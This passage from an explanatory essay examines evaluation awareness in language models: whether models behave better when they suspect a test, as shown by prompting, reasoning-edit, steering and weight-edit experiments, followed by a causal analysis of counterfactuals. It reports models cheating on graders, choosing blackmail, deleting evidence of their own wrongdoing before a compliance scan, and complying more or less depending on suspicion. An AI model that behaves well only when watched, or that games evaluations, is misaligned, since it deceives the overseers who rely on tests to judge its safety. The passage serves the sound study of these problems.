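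Another language model judged whether Gemini had acted ethically and read its full reasoning for signs that Gemini thought the situation was not what it appeared to be. The judge scored these signs from 0 to 5, where 0 and 1 meant no signs or faint ones, and 2 or more meant clear awareness. The team checked transcripts by hand and adjusted the judge's instructions until scores of 2 or more were unambiguous, so the judge probably missed some cases where Gemini expressed doubts vaguely.

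Gemini's misconduct was hardly rarer in the clearly aware transcripts than in the whole set. But the rate depended on what Gemini thought the artificial situation was for:

| What Gemini took the situation to be | Misconduct compared with Gemini's overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap, such as bait meant to provoke a safety violation | Lower |
| A safety evaluation that tests its ethics | Lower |
| A puzzle or a test of ability, such as a hacking contest | Higher |
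| A simulation or role-play with no real consequences | Higher |

In one transcript of the blackmail scenario, Gemini listed the affair, the deadline and the unreachable chief executive, and called them "a classic puzzle setup" with blackmail as the solution. A model that reasons like this has noticed that the scenario is fake but misunderstood what the researchers want to know.

So whether Gemini would have behaved worse had it not suspected a safety test depends on what it would have believed instead. These results suggest that it would have behaved worse if it had suspected a puzzle, but they don't settle what it would have done if it had thought the emails were real. In the three-credence example, a model might behave well when it thinks it is being graded and badly when it thinks it is in a story, and Gemini's transcripts fit that pattern.

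Google DeepMind reports this as an association and says it has no direct causal evidence. One possible explanation is that certain frames occur mostly in certain environments. The instructions for Secret Number describe it as a measure of algorithmic reasoning, so Gemini may see puzzles mostly in an environment where it would cheat anyway. Another is that Gemini first leans towards an action and then describes the situation to suit it. The team doubts that Gemini invents excuses for researchers to read, since most evaluations score a model's actions and ignore its reasons. That seems right about deliberate excuses, but a model could also drift into a convenient description without planning to. In one transcript, Gemini called the task an AI ethics test, wondered whether it contained a trap, and then manipulated the data while admiring the "incredibly clever puzzle".

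An experiment at OpenAI comes closer to showing a cause. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models they tested made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agents only that they were in an evaluation, it made no significant difference. Naming the evaluation's objective shifted success substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

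This supports the view that "it thinks it is being tested" is too coarse a variable, because it covers both tests of ethics and tests of ability. It is weaker evidence that the agents' beliefs about their situation made the difference, because naming the objective also tells them what counts as success. An agent told that the test is about respecting warnings might respect the next one only because someone just mentioned warnings.

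### Telling the model

The easiest way to change whether a model thinks it is being tested is to add a statement to the prompt, and at least one recent model responds strongly to this. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a scenario that tempts models to cheat and added a line at the start telling them that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34% without it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

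This was a few days' work on one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also looks inconsistent with the null result at OpenAI. The wording may explain the difference, because "measures agent behaviour" indicates something about the test's purpose and a bare announcement of an evaluation doesn't. Fable 5.2 may also be more sensitive to tests than the six models Hsu and Arnesen studied. Trying both statements on the same model would help separate these explanations.

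The effect may also be narrow. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a programming task with a flawed grader that nobody had set as a trap. Based on such runs, peralice judged that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model.

Prompts can also affect suspicion without mentioning tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on scenarios like the blackmail one. Suspicion depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surroundings were. It disappeared when the researchers removed instructions that asked the model to reflect on its own thinking. But without those instructions, a model may still be suspicious and just not mention it.

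### Changing the written reasoning

A model's chain of thought becomes input for its answer, so researchers can also edit the sentences in which it mentions a test. Bronson Schoen and colleagues did this in a 2025 study with OpenAI. Hobbhahn, one of the researchers, described the results in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Covert behaviour increased when they removed reasoning about being evaluated, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning from one transcript into another that had none.

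Hobbhahn calls the change statistically meaningful, but it was far from total. He suggests that the model may have several goals and care about the test only to some extent, or that deleting the visible remark may not remove a hidden suspicion that it is being tested.

Amelie Knecht, Lucas Florin and Thilo Hagendorff (2026) tried the same kind of edit as Schoen on eight open-weight reasoning models and found a much smaller effect. They used four sets of 500 questions, covering harmful requests, choices between aligned and misaligned actions, moral dilemmas and political opinions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) contrasts their result with Schoen's.

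In one experiment, researchers inserted a sentence about being tested, either at the start of the model's reasoning or about a third of the way through, and let the model continue. For comparison, they inserted a sentence of self-reflection unrelated to tests. In another experiment, they cut the reasoning just before the first mention of a test and resampled until the model finished without mentioning one. For comparison, they resampled from just after the mention.

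They measured the change in answers with Cohen's ω. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in category $i$ with the mention and $q_i$ the share without it, then

$$\omega = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(p_i - q_i)^2}{q_i}}.$$

By convention, an effect size of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. Inserting the sentence a third of the way through had an effect of at most 0.06 on each set of questions, averaged over the models, which is like an even split between two answers moving to 53–47. Removing mentions had an effect of at most 0.12.

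On political questions, the sentence moved answers 11.3 percentage points towards refusing to take a side when it came at the very start of the reasoning ($\omega = 0.27$), but had almost no effect when it came later ($\omega = 0.01$). Knecht and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. If so, mentioning the test is often a by-product of the decision rather than a reason for it.

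The averages understate how much some individual models changed. On political questions, GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moved 26 points towards left-leaning answers while others became noncommittal, and these shifts partly cancel in the average. On harmful requests, most of the effect came from one model, Qwen3-32B. The models also seldom gave unsafe answers to begin with, so there was little room for them to become safer when they suspected a test.

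The removal experiment was also difficult because models often mentioned the test again after the remark was deleted, and many runs reached the limit of 20 attempts. Whatever prompted the remark was apparently still present after the deletion. Editing remarks therefore tests what a model would have done had it not written that it might be in a test, which is a poor substitute for testing what it would have done had it not thought so.

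### Steering the model

Steering changes the model's internal activations without changing the text. If $v$ is a vector that supposedly represents the model's suspicion that it is being tested, researchers can weaken that suspicion by replacing the activations $a_l$ at layer $l$ with $a_l - \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

In the clearest demonstration, which Donnelly and colleagues describe, Tim Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints, which are labels for kinds of data, to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model towards thinking it was deployed made it add fewer type hints. This shows that steering can change a behaviour known to depend on evaluation. With ordinary models, researchers don't know beforehand whether the behaviour depends on evaluation.

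Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, examined three ordinary open-weight models. They wrote harmful requests in pairs, one with a plausible web address and one with an obviously fake one, and a judge marked the passages of reasoning in which the model suspected a test. A probe learned to recognise these passages from the activations. Its direction, $m$, then guided an edit to the model's weights. Abdelnabi and Salem picked the 800 rows of weights that pointed most nearly along $m$ and changed each of them by

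$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \alpha m.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the model's suspicion that it is being tested, and a negative $\alpha$ weakens it. This method has the same purpose as the usual kind of steering, but it changes weights instead of activations.

They then gave the models 150 pairs of requests to produce something harmful with a tool, such as forged transcripts from Stanford University and from "Test University". The table shows the percentage of requests each model carried out.

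| Model | Institution | Unedited | Towards suspicion | Away from suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2 | 56.3 | 28.8 |
| QwQ-32B | Fake | 69.7 | 85.2 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1 | 22.2 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fake | 37.5 | 42.2 | 68.0 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Fake | 20.8 | 40.2 | 15.4 |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen did more harm when they suspected they were being tested than when they did not. Qwen3 did about twice as much harm when Abdelnabi and Salem weakened its suspicion, but strengthening its suspicion also increased the harm slightly. If suspicion simply restrained Qwen3, strengthening it should have reduced the harm. Perhaps the effect of suspicion reverses at some level, or perhaps the edits also changed something else.

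There is some evidence for the second possibility. The probe was trained only on passages in which a model suspected that the user was testing it, but the edits also changed how often models called the scenario hypothetical. In QwQ, strengthening suspicion raised mentions of a test from 18% to 58% on the original requests, and mentions of a hypothetical scenario from 32% to 71%. As the AI Security Institute noted about Mythos 5, these two beliefs can distort results in opposite directions.

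The experiment also shows why observation is a bad guide to how suspicion affects compliance. Before any edit, QwQ carried out 16% of the original requests when it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't, so suspicion seemed to go with caution. But strengthening its suspicion made it more compliant on the tool tasks. Abdelnabi and Salem think the first pattern arose because the requests that aroused no suspicion were less harmful. The pattern before the edits and the effect of the edits come from different sets of requests, so the reversal is not exact. On the original requests and on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the judge's scores showed no significant change in compliance after the edits.

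### System cards from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards

Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, according to the model's 2025 system card (a safety report). The company tested 14 vectors that it thought might represent or support evaluation awareness. Ten came from a tool that splits activations into many components and gives them labels such as "fake or suspicious content" or "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

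Anthropic subtracted each vector in turn while the model worked through 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. Without steering, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in over 80% of them and never misbehaved. All 14 vectors made it voice suspicion less often. It misbehaved in 8% or 9% of scenarios with the most effective vectors, and in 0% to 5% with most of the others.

Ten randomly chosen components of the same strength reduced suspicion less and produced no misconduct, so the size of the disturbance alone probably does not explain the effect. Subtracting the vectors raised misconduct from zero to a few per cent on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misconduct stayed at zero on scenarios about financial crime.

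If all 14 vectors are acceptable ways of removing suspicion, the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 would have misbehaved had it thought the scenarios were real could be anything from 0% to 9%. Vectors or strengths that Anthropic did not try might give a higher rate. Anthropic adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent. This is a sensible way to look for hidden misconduct, but the resulting rates are poor estimates of how common misconduct would be in real use.

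One transcript shows how hard the results are to interpret. In the scenario, the model could delete evidence of its own wrongdoing before a compliance scan. Without steering, it refused and didn't mention a test. After Anthropic subtracted the vector for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", the model deleted the files. Anthropic sees this as suggestive evidence that the model had refused partly because it suspected a test without saying so. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about them, which is unusual even for misconduct in such scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, or pushed it into taking every action available.

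Google DeepMind distinguishes two cases. If a model behaves perfectly in a test, steering away its suspicion that it is being tested may expose misconduct that developers would want to know about, whatever side effects the steering has. But if a model misbehaves and says it is solving a puzzle, steering it into good behaviour is only weak evidence that it is safe.

Later system cards record more awareness of being tested, but don't always estimate its effect. Willison (2025) quotes the Claude Haiku 4.5 card, in which Anthropic withheld full results on blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime because the model so often said it was being tested. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a blog post on a later model, reports that suppressing awareness again increased misconduct, especially cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. In its June 2026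 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic states that the model voices awareness significantly more often than earlier models did.

The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a different measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the model's awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect the awareness to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

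Cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The scale makes this worse, because a high score presupposes that awareness affected a choice. A model that recognised every test but behaved no differently would score low, and so would a model that recognised none.

### Where the methods agree

The table below puts the experiments side by side. The figures for Abdelnabi and Salem are for requests that name real institutions.

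| Study | Method | Model | With more suspicion | With less suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Arnesen | Prompt that announces an evaluation | Six models | No significant change | Not tested |
| peralice | Prompt that mentions a benchmark of agent behaviour | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheating fell, 34% to 7% | Not tested |
| peralice | The same prompt | Claude Fable 5.1 | Little change, 57% to 53% | Not tested |
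| Schoen and colleagues | Edited reasoning | OpenAI models | Covert behaviour fell | Covert behaviour rose |
| Knecht and colleagues | Edited reasoning | Eight open-weight models | Small average change | Small average change |
| Anthropic | Steering | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | Misconduct rose from 0% to at most 9% |
| Abdelnabi and Salem | Edited weights | QwQ-32B | Harm rose, 36% to 56% | Harm fell, 36% to 29% |
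| Abdelnabi and Salem | Edited weights | Qwen3-32B | Little change, 20% to 22% | Harm rose, 20% to 42% |
| Abdelnabi and Salem | Edited weights | Distill-Qwen-32B | Harm rose, 12% to 28% | Harm fell, 12% to 9% |

Each method has at least one result in which suspecting a test reduces a model's misconduct. But hardly any two results differ only in method, because the models and tasks change too. Qwen3-32B is a partial exception. It accounted for most of the effect on harmful requests when Knecht and colleagues edited reasoning, and its compliance doubled when Abdelnabi and Salem edited its weights. This is weak evidence that sensitivity to tests is a property of particular models and appears under more than one method.

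The two models that did more harm when suspicious may have interpreted the situation differently. A request to forge a transcript for a made-up university looks like an exercise with no victim, whereas a scenario full of incriminating emails looks like a test of character. Under Google DeepMind's frames, suspicion should have opposite effects in the two cases, but none of these experiments checked which frame the models used.

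Researchers need to apply several methods to one model to find out whether the method itself matters. Donnelly and colleagues did so with a version of Qwen3.5-27B that prints a section sign (§) in its answer when it takes a prompt to be an evaluation. They either added one of three statements to the model's instructions or steered it with a vector from Hua and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign.

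| Prompts | No statement | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" | Steered to evaluation | Steered to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| WildChat, real conversations | 14.8 | 62.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

On exam questions, the sign remains in 98%, 0.1% and 91% of answers under the three methods of making the model less aware that it is being tested. Under the formal condition for ambiguous interventions, "reduce its evaluation awareness" therefore fails badly unless the claim also specifies how, or by how much.

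Donnelly and colleagues explain the gap between the two reassuring statements by noting that a deployed model can still face an evaluation. Telling the model "this is a real deployment" therefore doesn't rule out that someone is grading it, whereas "not an evaluation" does. But the effect of the second statement also has a less interesting explanation. The model links the sign with the word "evaluation", so the statement may lead it to leave out the sign even though it still recognises an exam question.

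### How one vector can change two things

A vector that reduces suspicion may also change other parts of the model's state. Suppose $s$ and $c$ are directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, that represent suspicion and caution about doing harm. A researcher looks for suspicion but finds the vector

$$v = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,c.$$

Subtracting $\alpha v$ lowers suspicion by $0.8\alpha$ and caution by $0.6\alpha$. Let $\beta_s$ be the amount by which misconduct rises when suspicion falls by one unit, and $\beta_c$ the same for caution. For small changes, misconduct rises by about

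$$\Delta M \approx \alpha\,(0.8\,\beta_s + 0.6\,\beta_c).$$

If suspicion has no effect on conduct, $\beta_s$ is zero, but misconduct still rises by $0.6\,\alpha\beta_c$. The researcher sees the model voice less suspicion and behave worse, as if suspicion had been restraining it. Comparing the result with random vectors might not expose the error, because a random vector is usually almost unrelated to both suspicion and caution.

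Anthropic could not rule out this possibility for Sonnet 4.5, though it thought it less likely because the contrasting prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour and none of the component labels was about ethics. But two concepts can be connected inside a model even if no label mentions both. Models will write lines for a fictional villain that they would refuse to write as advice, so a representation of fiction could easily be connected to what the model is willing to do.

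The ICML paper *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found such a connection in Kimi K2.5, the most test-aware open-weight model in its survey. It tested nine contrasts as steering vectors, including four from Anthropic's system cards. Of these four, only the contrast between fiction and reality also worked on Kimi, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. This doesn't show that Anthropic's vector had the same fault in Claude. But the same contrast was one of at least two vectors that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour when Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 during longer audits.

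A new vector in the same paper, an "eval-awareness nudge", could raise or lower awareness, and harm fell at every strength. The paper suggests that this vector captures the tendency to talk about awareness, and not harmfulness directly. If reduced awareness by itself made Kimi more harmful, we would expect harm to rise in at least some of the runs that lowered awareness. The two vectors therefore lead to different conclusions about what Kimi would have done with less awareness, and at least one of them must have changed something besides awareness.

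The paper also separates recognising a situation from choosing how to act in it. It uses a model that behaves differently in tests because of other training, and splits the usual direction from deployment to evaluation into "context probes" for recognition and "behaviour probes" for action. Steering with one of the context probes made the model act more as it does in tests, without a matching increase in its remarks about tests.

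This is stronger evidence that recognising the test helps cause the change in behaviour than steering with the combined direction would be, since the combined direction might affect behaviour directly rather than through the belief. In further experiments, they steered the model while removing another component, and concluded that remarks about the test reinforce the change in behaviour once it has begun. That would explain why deleting remarks had a real but partial effect in Schoen's study.

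### Checking what the model believed

All these experiments need some way to tell whether the model's belief changed. Most count the model's remarks about being tested, which can be misleading. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, which would suggest that awareness had fallen. But when the institute asked after the interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

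Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested may itself raise suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) warns that measuring only one facet of awareness can give an incomplete picture.

When a model remarks on a test, it may suspect the intent behind a request, for instance that the user wants to see whether it will refuse, or it may recognise the format of a test question. Donnelly and colleagues had a judge count the two separately in the reasoning of ordinary Qwen3.5-27B. On MMLU, 34.5% of the transcripts mentioned a test question and none mentioned an intent to evaluate. On HarmBench, 0.5% mentioned a test question and 14.0% mentioned an intent to evaluate. A single count of "evaluation awareness" would combine two beliefs that arise in different situations and may well affect conduct differently.

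Donnelly and colleagues used the version of the model that prints a section sign to label each prompt by whether the model had treated it as an evaluation. Earlier work lacked such labels. They used the labels to test three ways of reading activations. Linear probes look for a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. The Jacobian Lens translates activations into the words they make more likely. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model adapted to answer questions about activations, such as whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The researchers built all three from the ordinary model, so none could have learned what the sign meant.

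Each method's score is its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher reading to a randomly chosen case with the sign than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The table shows the results just before the model starts to reason, when all three methods performed best.

| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
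| Best Jacobian Lens reading | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Best Activation Oracle reading | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Probe from Hua and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The scores on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, deserve little weight because the first word of each prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", by itself predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.97. The scores in the first three rows are also somewhat inflated, because they are the best of many readings, chosen after seeing the results. On Triggers, the pairs of harmful requests from Abdelnabi and Salem, no method did clearly better than chance.

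Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current methods can't yet reliably detect unspoken awareness, even in a model that relies on fairly obvious cues. But the sign is an imperfect label. Across 3,176 prompts, it tended to appear more often when the ordinary model mentioned a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but slightly less often when the model mentioned an intent to evaluate (−0.09). The methods therefore failed to detect something close to recognising an exam. They might do better or worse at detecting the warehouse assistant's suspicion that the manager's order is a test of its honesty.

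The last row of the table poses the biggest problem for steering experiments. Donnelly and colleagues found that the vector from Hua and colleagues was the most effective for steering. On Triggers, it raised the share of answers with the sign from 5% to 46% in one direction and lowered it to zero in the other. Yet as a probe on the same prompts, it could not predict which answers would carry the sign. A vector can therefore control a response without tracking the state that normally produces it, so a researcher who uses one to make a model less suspicious can't assume that it also measures how suspicious the model was to begin with.

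## What is held fixed when a belief is changed

Even if a laboratory could set the warehouse assistant's confidence that it is being tested to any value, and check that the change had worked, the laboratory would still have to decide what else to hold fixed. The candidates are the prompt, the assistant's other beliefs, the reasoning it had already written, and the random numbers used to pick its words.

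### Which other facts stay true

Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in 1947. The claim that an unstruck match would have lit if struck relies on background facts, such as the oxygen in the room, but it can't rely on every fact, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman called the facts we may keep "cotenable" with striking the match, but could not find a satisfactory definition of the word. Logical consistency is too weak a test, because a match can be struck and stay unlit without contradiction. We could call a fact cotenable if it would still have held if somebody had struck the match, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that definition is circular, because it uses one counterfactual to explain another.

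The same circle appears with the warehouse assistant. We may hold fixed its remark that the situation might be a test only if it would still have written that while believing the use was real, which is another counterfactual claim about the assistant. A structural causal model avoids the circle because its equations specify what depends on what. But somebody has to write the equations, and it is hard to say which of an assistant's beliefs depend on which others.

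Quine's example of two composers shows why. Georges Bizet was French and Giuseppe Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? In a passage that Rieger quotes, Quine wonders whether any coherent theory could decide between these answers. On Lewis's account both answers are false, because a world where both men are Italian is as close to ours as one where both are French. On Stalnaker's account neither is definitely true. In *What If Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*, Shaffer (2016) argues that such pairs can be explained in purely epistemic terms, without treating the sentences themselves as vague.

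The assistant's beliefs can conflict in a similar way. It has read that the company is called Example Foods, and it thinks nobody would give a real company that name. If it had believed that the use was real, it would have needed a different view of the name. It might have concluded that a real company does have this name, or that the manager had left a placeholder in a template. In the first case, the failed readings concern food that people will eat. In the second, the assistant might think the records are a draft that nobody will use and see no harm in changing them.

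Experiments that edit a single belief run into this problem. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, used an existing editing method to make GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, place the Louvre in Rome. They then inferred random draws that could have produced some of the model's earlier sentences, and reused those draws to find how the sentences would have read after the edit. In one original, Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308. In the new version, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues treat such changes as side effects or spurious associations, since an ideal edit would change only the location. But if the Louvre had been in Rome, a pope would be a more plausible founder than a Frenchman, so whether the pope is a mistake depends on which facts were supposed to stay the same.

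Other results are harder to defend. After a similar edit moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand, one sentence listed Uluru, an Australian landmark, as a place to find them there. The edits also changed unrelated text. Continuations of random Wikipedia sentences differed from the originals by about 10% to 15%, even though this editing method was the most precise that Ravfogel and colleagues tried.

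### Keeping the prompt or changing it

Lewis's ranking of possible worlds bears on whether to keep the prompt. It favours worlds that match ours perfectly until shortly before the change, so we should not normally "backtrack", his term for reasoning from the changed fact back to different causes. In an example he took from P. B. Downing, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis regarded the first answer as standard and thought the second needed a special context.

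The rule against backtracking keeps the assistant's scenario word for word and changes only the assistant's belief. Pearl's interventions do the same by cutting a variable off from its usual causes. The advantage is that any difference in conduct comes from the belief, because the manager's request, the readings and the inspector's visit all stay the same. The resulting state need not be absurd, since an assistant could overlook the company's name, as a person could.

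This problem gets worse as the evidence becomes more obvious. If the prompt states that the conversation is an evaluation, changing only the belief produces an assistant that reads this statement and doesn't believe it. It might refuse because it thinks the manager is lying. Its behaviour then depends on how it handles a contradiction, which is not what the researcher asked about. It may also infer from the prompt that it is being tested, unless the laboratory holds the belief at its new value for every later token.

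Rewriting the prompt avoids the contradiction. An assistant that believes it is in real use usually has a prompt from a real company, so backtracking is the sensible choice for predicting conduct after release. But a different prompt also affects conduct in other ways, and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, found that small changes in wording can be enough to alter what a model writes. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, write a story about Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same random draws. Lyra reaches for treasure that fades away and ends up alone, while Maeve wishes for her lost love, who returns. Removing the adjective "trusty" from the description of the ship also changed the story.

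If a captain's name can decide whether a story ends happily, renaming the warehouse company could change the records without changing what the assistant believes about tests. A laboratory can estimate this effect by swapping one realistic company name for another, which should leave the belief unchanged. If these swaps change conduct as much as removing the giveaway does, the experiment has not shown that the belief matters. If removing the giveaway has a consistently larger effect across many rewritten scenarios, the belief is a better explanation, although the rewrites may also have some other change in common.

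### The reasoning already written

The assistant's reasoning raises the question again, because it comes after the belief and before the conduct. Let B be the belief, R the reasoning text and Y the conduct, with $U_R$ and $U_Y$ for the random draws behind the last two:

$$R = g(B, U_R), \qquad Y = h(B, R, U_Y).$$

The total effect of changing the belief includes any effect that passes through the assistant's written reasoning. To measure it, a researcher sets B to the new value and lets the assistant write its reasoning again. To measure the direct effect, which excludes that route, the researcher sets B to the new value but keeps the original reasoning.

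The two effects can be very different. Suppose the assistant falsifies the records with these probabilities:

| What the assistant believes | Reasoning from a suspicious assistant | Reasoning from an unsuspicious assistant |
|---|---|---|
| This is a test | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| This is real use | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The total effect of believing in real use is $0.50 - 0.20 = 0.30$. The direct effect with the original reasoning held fixed is only 0.05, so the belief works mostly by changing what the assistant writes. If the researcher instead holds fixed the reasoning of an unsuspicious assistant, the direct effect is 0.10. So "the direct effect" is ambiguous until the researcher specifies which text to hold fixed.

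Chatzi and colleagues measured both effects in invented census records. They asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct to make up people and list their attributes in a fixed order, with sex near the beginning and income near the end. They removed people with no income, which left 114, and then changed each person's sex. They found the direct effect on income by holding fixed the attributes in between, such as marital status and occupation, and the total effect by regenerating those attributes as well.

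By both measures, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. The total effect varied more from person to person. In the original records, men and women had the same median income, so comparing the medians would have suggested that the model treated them alike.

Editing the reasoning measures neither effect. If a researcher deletes the assistant's remark about a test, the result shows only what the assistant would have done if that one sentence had been missing. The remaining sentences still come from an assistant that suspected a test, and they may dwell on honesty because it thought somebody was grading its honesty. This may partly explain why experiments that edit reasoning have found effects ranging from substantial to almost none.

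What is held fixed also depends on when the belief changes. If it changes before the assistant writes anything, there is no reasoning to keep. If it changes just before the final answer, all the reasoning stays, and the total effect from that point on is the same as the direct effect. Someone who wants to know how the assistant would act in deployment needs the total effect from the start of the conversation. The direct effect matters more to someone who monitors the assistant by reading its reasoning, because a large direct effect means that a belief can change what the assistant does without changing the reasoning it writes.

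### Linking the random draws

Regenerating the reasoning requires new random draws. Suppose the assistant falsifies the records with probability 0.2 when it suspects a test and 0.5 when it believes the use is real. In the recorded conversation, it suspected a test and did not falsify them. What is the chance that it would have falsified them if it had believed the use was real?

The obvious answer is 0.5. But good behaviour in the recorded conversation is evidence about the random draws, and whether that evidence matters depends on how the draws in the actual and imagined cases are related. To keep things simple, let one random number between 0 and 1 decide the whole conversation, and suppose that a suspicious assistant misbehaves when the number is below 0.2. There are at least three ways to fill in the imagined case:

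- The same number applies, and the assistant misbehaves when it is below 0.5. Since the assistant behaved well, the number was at least 0.2. It would have misbehaved if the number was between 0.2 and 0.5, which has probability $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$.
- The program draws a new number. The recorded conversation then tells us nothing about it, and the chance is 0.5.
- The same number applies, but the assistant misbehaves when it is 0.5 or above. The chance is $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$.

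The table shows what each assumption implies for 100 conversations.

| Link between the draws | Misbehaves under both beliefs | Only when suspicious | Only when it believes the use is real | Under neither | Chance after good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 20 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 30/80 = 0.375 |
| Independent | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40/80 = 0.5 |
| Opposite direction | 0 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 50/80 = 0.625 |

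In every row, the assistant misbehaves in 20 conversations when it is suspicious and in 50 when it believes the use is real. An experiment that only measures these rates cannot distinguish the rows, however many conversations it includes, because each conversation shows what the assistant does under only one of the two beliefs.

No other way of linking the draws can take the answer outside this range. If $p_0$ is the probability of misconduct under the actual belief and $p_1$ the probability under the alternative, the chance of misconduct after good behaviour lies between

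$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{1 - p_0} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min\left(1,\; \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0}\right).$$

This chance is an example of what Pearl calls the probability of sufficiency, the probability that making the change would have produced an outcome that did not occur. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain the decisions of image classifiers, and proposes giving an interval when the causal model is only partly specified. Here that interval is 0.375 to 0.625.

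### The Gumbel-max model

With more than two outcomes, different choices of link can make contradictory counterfactual claims certain. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four unnamed outcomes. For the assistant, these could be asking a question, refusing, warning the inspector and falsifying the records. Their respective probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the actual belief, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative.

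A simple sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability, and picks the outcome whose interval contains a random number. If the assistant refused, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the same number but the alternative belief, the assistant would certainly have warned the inspector, because that whole range lies within the interval for "warns the inspector". But if the sampler listed the last two outcomes in the other order, which changes no probabilities, the range would lie within the interval for "falsifies the records", and the assistant would certainly have falsified them.

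The first of these answers is also odd in itself. The change of belief makes a warning less likely and leaves the probability of refusal the same, yet it turns a refusal into a warning. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability to exclude such results. Suppose outcome i occurred. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the actual probabilities of i and another outcome j, and $p_i'$ and $p_j'$ are the new ones, then

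$$\frac{p_i'}{p_i} \ge \frac{p_j'}{p_j} \quad \text{implies that j would not have occurred instead.}$$

The outcome can switch only to one whose probability has grown by a larger factor than its own. A refusal could therefore become falsification, whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but not a warning.
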